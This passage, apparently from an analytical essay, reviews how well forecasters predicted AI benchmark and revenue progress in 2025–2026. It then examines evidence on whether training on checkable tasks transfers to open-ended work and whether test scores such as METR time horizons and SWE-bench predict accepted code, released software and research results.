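Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through an AI newsletter or posts on X. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, far sooner than most researchers did.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
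| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

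Two of the forecasts were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. Some SWE-bench problems are faulty, which may explain part of the shortfall. Many forecasters answered after o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench, so the starting values for those benchmarks understate what these forecasters knew.

Respondents made their largest error on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the error. Even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. They predicted test scores better than they predicted AI's effects on the rest of the world. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data about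 those effects.

A more dramatic forecast for the same year overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 a group that included Kokotajlo and Lifland published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances far beyond human ability during 2027. The group's own review, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that the measurable parts of the scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

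SWE-bench scores again rose less than predicted. In the scenario, they rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company was worth $500 billion by October, a value it reached in June in the scenario.

The overall figure of 65% depends on some debatable choices. The group averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. On coding time horizons, AI advanced at 1.04 times the expected pace when compared with one version of the group's forecast, but at 0.66 times when compared with the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

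The group also judged that AI had sped up AI research less than expected. Most of that shortfall arose because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. It did so because a METR trial, reported after the scenario appeared, found that software developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) said that this revision arguably made the grade too harsh. One of the graders later told readers of the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast.

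During 2025 the group moved its forecasts to later dates. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The scenario placed its final burst of progress in 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, that burst would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

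While these unusually optimistic forecasters were moving their dates later, a broader panel of experts was still underestimating progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

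A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more problems than those models combined, which is weak evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks.

The panel's next error is harder to attribute to a small test. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model at the time could complete tasks of an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was only 18 minutes short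 of the median expert's forecast, and the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

### Better forecasts or higher guesses

A forecaster who always underestimates AI progress can reduce their overall error by raising every forecast, without learning anything about which abilities will improve. But the new forecasts would be too high wherever AI advanced slowly.

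Before 2022, forecasters sometimes overestimated AI progress and sometimes underestimated it. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved questions from July 2021 that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones*, an essay by one of the site's users, gives examples of both errors. AlphaStar beat a professional at StarCraft II in January 2019, six months before the crowd expected such a win. But the predicted date for complete mastery of the game kept moving back, staying about seven months away. The crowd's date for mastering the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must make a long series of precise moves before scoring, had passed two and a half years earlier without success.

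The contrast between 2022 and 2025 is less clear evidence of improvement than it seems, because different people answered different questions. Hypermind's forecasters were generalists, while those who did well on the 2025 tests were mostly people who followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast. Within the 2025 group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected it later, so their accuracy does little to show which long-term view is right. Similarly, in the Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a global catastrophe was.

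Following the same people over time gives a better test. Steinhardt's forecasts improved between 2021 and 2022, and his published reasons show he had learned something about where gains come from. But he is one person, and he forecast only two scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of how well calibrated each type of forecaster is.

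The Institute's expert panel is larger but gives less information about accuracy. The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical about AI than the experts in 2022, now expect it to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. The Mythos result suggests that even the superforecasters' raised forecasts were too low.

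Even specialists' detailed forecasts can go wrong because of a single number. Cotra had earlier built a well-known model that estimated when transformative AI would arrive from the computing power it might need. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who found that she was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that better algorithms would add about 30% a year, when the true figure was around 200%. Her 30% figure came mainly from a study of one image-recognition task that was already easy, where most of the simple improvements had been made. Cotra had said she was least sure about this part of the model.

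In January 2026 Cotra made ten new forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones 20%. She scored the forecasts in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and it had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO, where several systems got full marks. It could probably also make a simple story game. Cotra was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and thought it was close to making a coherent four-minute film.

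AI had not clearly completed any of the harder tasks, although it had come close to producing a paper for a top mathematics journal. It had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a computer could check, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper itself. It was far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which takes months of dealing with caterers, photographers and a seating chart.

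Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of December, four easy and one hard. Three or four successes by August is ahead of schedule, but ten forecasts are too few to show that the probabilities were wrong. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and roughly on track in organising events. She did not automatically raise the probabilities she gave to more extreme developments. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thought this also made them easier for AI than most work.

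## Whether training on games and checkable problems improves open-ended answers

Easily specified tasks are also convenient for training language models. The usefulness of results on bounded tasks for forecasting depends partly on how much this training improves a model's work on tasks that a program can't grade.

Scores on bounded and open-ended tasks can rise together simply because larger pretraining runs improve both. That correlation would not last if developers shifted their effort to practice on checkable problems and the practice improved nothing else. Scores on those problems would keep rising while open-ended work fell behind. But if practice on one kind of task improves performance on another, which researchers call transfer, then bounded progress itself produces some open-ended progress. Researchers can test for transfer by training copies of one model on different tasks and comparing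 the results.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Most comparisons between the two main forms of reinforcement learning for language models change both the training prompts and the source of the reward. Verifiable rewards are used for problems with known answers, while reward models are usually used for requests from ordinary conversation. If conversational training makes a model better at conversation, the improvement could come from the requests it trained on or from how its answers were scored.

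Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model (4 billion parameters) not yet trained to act as an assistant. Each copy received 5,000 prompts from one of three collections, or from a mixture of them. The collections were competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many fields (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

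An automatic checker or a reward model scored each answer. Outside mathematics, the checker was a small network that compared the final answer with the known correct one. The reward model judged the whole response without access to a correct answer. The learning algorithm and the number of passes through the prompts were the same with either scorer.

The table shows five of the nine tests. MATH500 is a sample from MATH, the test whose 2022 scores surprised forecasters. AIME is a harder mathematics contest, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are the open-ended tests. In both, a much larger language model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.

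| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many fields | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
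| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training produced a MATH500 score 0.6 points below that from training on competition mathematics with a checker, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. On AIME, the gap was 2.6 points. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of their set-ups with a different random seed, most scores moved by up to 2 points, so the MATH500 gap is too small to be meaningful and the AIME gap is uncertain.

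The open-ended scores varied far more, depending on both the reward and the prompts. Replacing the checker with the reward model on mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. The same change added 12.7 points on questions from many fields, probably because correct answers to those questions can differ more in quality. Training with the reward model on chat prompts produced the highest scores.

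Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model, had trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions as the models that used 5,000, but it scored about the same, with 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. With chat prompts and the reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000. The runs with more prompts also trained for more steps, so either could have caused the improvement.

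An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same asymmetry. Chat training gave it nearly the same MATH500 score as training on mathematics with the checker (81.0 against 82.4), but a much higher AlpacaEval 2 score (63.6 against 35.6). Training with smaller reward models also led to much better open-ended answers than training with the checker.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model captures some of what makes an answer correct. People tend to prefer correct answers, so a network trained on their preferences can reward sound reasoning even without the solution. A program that checks only final answers gives no extra reward for a clear explanation or useful advice.

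### What the checker adds to open-ended answers

Training on competition mathematics, with only the checker supplying the reward, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9 and the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2. At first sight these gains are large, at 45% and 71% of the gains from chat training, although nothing in the mathematics training rewarded good conversation. For a forecaster, they matter as much as the shortfall against the reward model.

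However, the untrained model did badly partly because it had never learned to answer a question and stop. On Arena-Hard it hit the length limit in 25.6% of its answers, versus 3.2% after the mathematics training. Learning to finish an answer would help with almost any request, whatever the subject of the practice problems.

A model that can already follow instructions and hold a conversation gives a more informative test of training on checkable problems. Yin and colleagues also trained one such model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on mathematics with a checker raised its score only from 20.8 to 23.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 26.0 to 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while chat training raised the scores to 35.1 and 45.9. The model also improved less at mathematics than Qwen had, by about 3 points on MATH500, so there was less improvement to transfer.

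In another experiment, the Qwen model that had finished its chat training was trained further on mathematics with the checker. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, and its Arena-Hard score barely changed. Further training on questions from many fields left both scores about the same. Training on checkable problems therefore helped turn a raw model into a usable assistant, but did little to improve the open-ended answers of one that was already usable. The assistants that companies sell are already usable, so the raw model's large improvement is a poor guide to how more training on mathematics will affect them.

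### From games to other problems

Three studies have tested transfer from games to other tasks, using language models instead of a dedicated program such as AlphaGo Zero.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (*Play to Generalize*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts pictures as well as text, on two simple games. In Snake, the model was given a 10-by-10 board and had to name the best and worst next moves for a snake that must reach apples without hitting anything. In Rotation, it was given two pictures of an object and had to determine whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The training used 36,000 examples from each game, none of which included a worked mathematical solution.

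After training on the games, the model's score on arithmetic questions about pictures of blocks rose from 54.9% to 81.7%, but its average on three tests of visual mathematics rose by only 2.9 points. The skills that transferred were fairly specific. Training on Snake helped more with coordinates, while training on Rotation helped more with angles and lengths.

Two controls make this good evidence that the model learned something from the games. When Xie and colleagues rewarded random moves in Snake, the average across mathematics, geometry and block questions rose only from 49.1% to 49.4%. With correct rewards, it rose to 62.3%. The prompts also contained mathematical hints, such as advice to calculate the distance to the nearest apple, but the average still reached 59.5% without them.

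The claim that training on games improves geometry more than training on mathematics does is much weaker. The game-trained model beat MM-Eureka, which was trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. Almost all of that lead came from one test, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the model it was built from scored 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like a failure to give answers in the expected form than a lack of geometric ability. MM-Eureka scored slightly higher on the other geometry test.

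In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model practised on small boards of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its score then roughly doubled on a simplified version of Tetris and tripled on a block-stacking problem set out in two dimensions. It did not improve when the block-stacking problem was given as ordinary text, so it may have learned more about grids than about planning in general. It also did better in a simulated online shop, but practice at acting over many turns could explain part of that gain.

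The model did not improve at school mathematics, though it already solved 89.5% of the problems and had little room for improvement. Its score on a coding test fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. Training on simplified Tetris produced a similar pattern, with smaller improvements on planning and shopping tasks.

In a broader experiment, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (*GlyphBench*, 2026) trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested the three copies and the original model on 3,100 puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. The game-trained copy solved 63.5%, the mathematics-trained copy 62.3%, the programming-trained copy 59.0% and the original model 56.0%.

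The games-trained copy had a small lead over the mathematics-trained copy when answers could run to about 32,000 tokens, but it trailed at limits of 2,000 and 8,000. Each copy also came from a single training run, and 100 fixed problems offer much less variety than 100 games that keep generating new situations. Training on games helped with puzzles about as much as training on this small set of mathematics problems, which is still notable because none of the games required a written solution. Some of the puzzles were games, but the improvement remained when Creus Castanyer and colleagues left those out.

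| Practice | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake and Rotation | Arithmetic about pictured blocks | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| Snake and Rotation | Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Snake and Rotation | Visual mathematics | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Snake and Rotation | College-level questions in six disciplines | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Sokoban | Simplified Tetris (one kind of piece) | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Sokoban | Block stacking in two dimensions | 9.0% | 29.5% |
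| Sokoban | Simulated online shopping | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Sokoban | Coding | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| 100 text games | Reasoning Gym puzzles | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| 100 text games | Contest mathematics | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 text games | Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 9.6% | 7.2% |

Scores improved most on tasks that resemble the games, with grids, spatial relations or short puzzles. The drop on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance, and the score on a harder set of software problems rose slightly. A computer can check the results of every test in the table, so these studies measure transfer from one bounded task to another, which is easier than transfer from games to writing a good essay.

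### Practising on more kinds of problem

If each game teaches a fairly specific skill, training on many kinds of problem should carry over more widely. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested this with 400 programs that each generate endless problems of one kind and check the answers. The problems include sorting lists, solving sudoku and finding integrals. When the model gets at least 90% right at the current hardest level, the program adds a harder one.

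Researchers trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem and tested them on 50 kinds not used in training. Each increase in the number of kinds improved every model's results. Even one of the programs that generate the problems can produce an unlimited number, so a shortage of examples cannot explain why models trained on fewer kinds did worse.

Zeng and colleagues then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving on its original set of 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 kinds raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised the score by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing.

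This is the best evidence that developers can extend transfer by adding variety. But none of the six tests was open-ended, and Zeng and colleagues left tasks such as creative writing to future work. Such tasks lack an automatic check and are hard to rank by difficulty.

The training method also affects whether gains carry over to other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked answers. Models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved on other tasks, including some that do not require reasoning, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning often got worse at non-reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of only a few relevant tokens, while supervised fine-tuning changed those of many irrelevant ones.

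The other experiments support part of this. Yin and colleagues found that training Qwen to copy 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 65.8, and Xie and colleagues found that supervised training on the Snake data made their model worse at mathematics and geometry. But reinforcement learning can also lower scores on other tasks. Sokoban practice lowered the coding score in *lmgame-Bench*, and extra mathematics practice lowered the chat-trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2.

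### Did the models learn to reason better?

Pretraining had already exposed these models to a lot of mathematics and code, so a few hours of reinforcement learning might mainly have taught them to use what they already knew. Several of Yin and colleagues' results support this explanation. Training on 1,000 chat prompts produced more than half the improvement on MATH500 that training on 5,000 did. The mathematics prompts contained almost no programming, yet training on them raised the HumanEval score by 24 points.

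Before training on mathematics, the larger Qwen model scored only 32.9 on HumanEval, far below the smaller model's 58.5. After training, it scored 87.2. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming. It could probably already solve many of the problems but did not present its solutions in a usable form.

Presentation explains much less of the improvement in mathematics. Before training, the smaller model reasoned correctly but formatted its answer badly on only 1.8% of MATH500 problems, while it made reasoning errors on 26.6%. Training on mathematics cut reasoning errors to 19.6%.

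Giving each model many attempts is a better test of whether training added new ability. If training only makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find, the untrained model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. Across three years of AIME problems, the untrained model solved 33.3% at least once in 32 attempts, while the mathematics-trained model solved 38.9% and the chat-trained model 36.7%. Training therefore seems to have made the model able to solve a few more problems.

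The result differed on the 2026 exam, the most recent of the three and so the least likely to have appeared in pretraining. The untrained model solved 36.7% of the problems within 32 attempts, compared with 30.0% for the mathematics-trained model and 26.7% for the chat-trained model. The exam has only 30 problems, so these are differences of two and three problems, too few to be conclusive.

Users benefit even when a model improves only by making better use of what it learned in pretraining. But this kind of improvement may run out, which matters for forecasts. Once the model reliably uses what it already knows, more practice can help only by teaching it something new.

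When Yin and colleagues corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat-trained Qwen still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0 to 62.8, almost the same gap as without the correction. Longer answers could otherwise explain the lead, since people and language models often prefer them. The chat-trained model did write longer answers on AlpacaEval 2, with a median of 729 tokens compared with about 440 for the models trained with a checker, but that benchmark's scores already adjust for length.

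In *GlyphBench*, by contrast, game training shortened the average answer from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%. Some of the 7-point improvement on puzzles could therefore come from finishing in time. Mathematics and programming practice also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so finishing in time does not explain why the three kinds of practice led to different scores.

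The choice of judge matters more. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the main open-ended comparisons, and Yin and colleagues repeated three of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model still came first, but its lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. Both judges are language models, and the reward model is based on one, so all three may share preferences that people do not have. If so, the study exaggerates the advantage of chat training over training with the checker. The study did not include a comparison by human readers, which would help to settle this.

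### From small models to the largest ones

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and each of Yin and colleagues' training runs took only 20 to 27 hours on a single graphics processor. The experiments tested single answers rather than long tasks, and the models did not use the extended reasoning that many current models do. There is no answer key for a good reply to one request, but writing one is much easier than carrying out a research project.

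Results at this scale could understate or overstate the gains for leading models. The leading companies can train on many more than 400 kinds of problem, and Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that the extra variety would increase transfer. A larger model might also learn more general methods from the same practice. But the leading models already use their pretraining well and have already been trained in conversation, so they may gain less from checkable practice than a raw 4-billion-parameter model did.

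Comparing commercial models does not resolve this, because a new model usually differs from the previous one in its pretraining and reward models as well as its practice on checkable problems. Nobody outside the company can tell which change improved its essays. A convincing test would take two copies of a leading model already trained for conversation, train only one further on mathematics and code, and have people compare their open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it.

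## Whether test scores predict performance on real work

A less direct approach is to compare how finished models score on automatically marked tests with how people judge their work on tasks in the same field that no program can fully mark. Software offers the best evidence, because experts have reviewed some of the code that passed automatic tests. Mathematics and AI research offer fewer direct comparisons, but the work is more open-ended.

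### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known bounded measure for software is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts.

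Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, σ is an S-shaped function, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. This horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model may finish them much faster or more slowly.

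Horizons doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The length of task that a model completes 80% of the time was four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The best models also fail few of the tasks, which makes their limits hard to locate. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

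Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve either. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are, on average, only slightly harder for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

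### Messier tasks

METR's original tasks leave out much of what makes real work messy. They all had to be scorable by a program, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

To estimate how much was missing, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that tend to make real work harder and gave each of the longer tasks one point for every feature it had. The features include an unfamiliar situation, irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the model works, and no way to check an answer along the way. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

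Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, by roughly 8% for each point of messiness. If this pattern held for tasks as messy as writing a research paper, it would remove between half and nearly all of a model's expected success, but the collection has no task that could show whether it does.

Messiness lowered success rates without slowing improvement. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks that take a person less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier tasks. This is good evidence that ability on moderately messy work rises with ability on tidy work. Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the messiness features partly because they expected the models of the time to struggle with them, so the 8% penalty may be too large, especially for later models.

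One of their experiments shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task harder for a model. The task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers, and the instructions said to look in the "AR report". In a messier version, the folders and files had meaningless names and the instructions did not say which paper to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the tidy version, o1 often searched for "AR report", missed the paper because it was called the "ARA report", and guessed.

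### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

A more direct check is to have a program and an expert judge the same code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor general quality.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 bugs. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

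After that adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. They rejected some for poor style alone, but others failed to fix the bug or broke something else.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

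The gap between automatic scores and acceptance rates may also be growing, but the evidence is shaky. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores. That difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if one counts only models that were the best available when they came out. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the automatic score.

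It has been easier to predict the automatic score than to infer from it how many patches maintainers would accept. In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would fix 87% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs by January 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was 6 points too high. On METR's figures, anyone who took the score as the share of patches a maintainer would accept would have overestimated that share by about four times as much.

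### From written code to finished projects

An accepted patch is only one step towards a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: code autocompletion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

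| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by "weak links", stages such as reviewing code and launching a product that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, their production formula becomes

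output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's contribution and H is human effort. If both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling A raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited A raises it only to 1.26, because the human stage has not become any faster.

The small rise in releases does not by itself show that the models lack an ability, because even flawless code would have to wait for somebody to review it. But the work people still do, such as deciding whether a change is good enough and whether a product is ready, is also the most open-ended. If models could do this work reliably and people trusted them with it, the number of releases should start to catch up with the amount of code.

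Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025 across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them, and the data do not show which. The study also does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where the effects could differ.

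The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. When the index was published in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, while models released that year could fix about four in five of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The freelance projects were longer and often involved images or 3D models, so open-endedness is only one reason for the difference. The 2.5% result also doesn't show what agents can do now.

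### From contest answers to open problems

In mathematics, AI has moved much more quickly from bounded tests to original results. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. FrontierMath is harder but still bounded, because its problems have known answers. The best score that month on Tier 4, its hardest section, was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared the section saturated.

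Epoch AI also compiled a set of 68 open problems, which have no answer key, from the many that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In September 2026, AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. So a model can come close to a perfect score on very hard problems with known answers while AI solves only about 3% of a list of open ones. Part of this contrast comes from selection, because a list of unsolved problems leaves out any that were easy enough for people or earlier AI systems to solve.

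In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Even for a checked proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript and decide whether the theorem is interesting. The manuscripts are strong evidence that AI can produce new mathematics in quantity. To estimate how often it succeeds, researchers need a fixed list of problems, such as Epoch AI's, where failures count too.

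The manuscripts appeared fifteen months after the Olympiad result. The researchers surveyed in 2022 had expected about ten years between AI succeeding in the contest and routinely proving publishable theorems. The two periods are not directly comparable, because the manuscripts do not show that AI now routinely proves such theorems.

This speed may not carry over to other fields. Lean gives mathematicians a nearly perfect check on one part of their work, the correctness of proofs, so developers can use it to train models as they would on a game. Software tests are a weaker check, as the maintainers' reviews show, and nobody has a comparable check for whether a research question is worth asking.

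### Research tasks inside and outside the laboratories

Some research has a clear score but leaves the method open. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. METR estimated that people spend around $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, mostly on ideas that fail.

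METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were better value than people only on budgets below a threshold that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. The agents could check their score at any time, so poor feedback does not explain their modest results. They also started from a program that people had already improved about 77 times, which left few easy gains.

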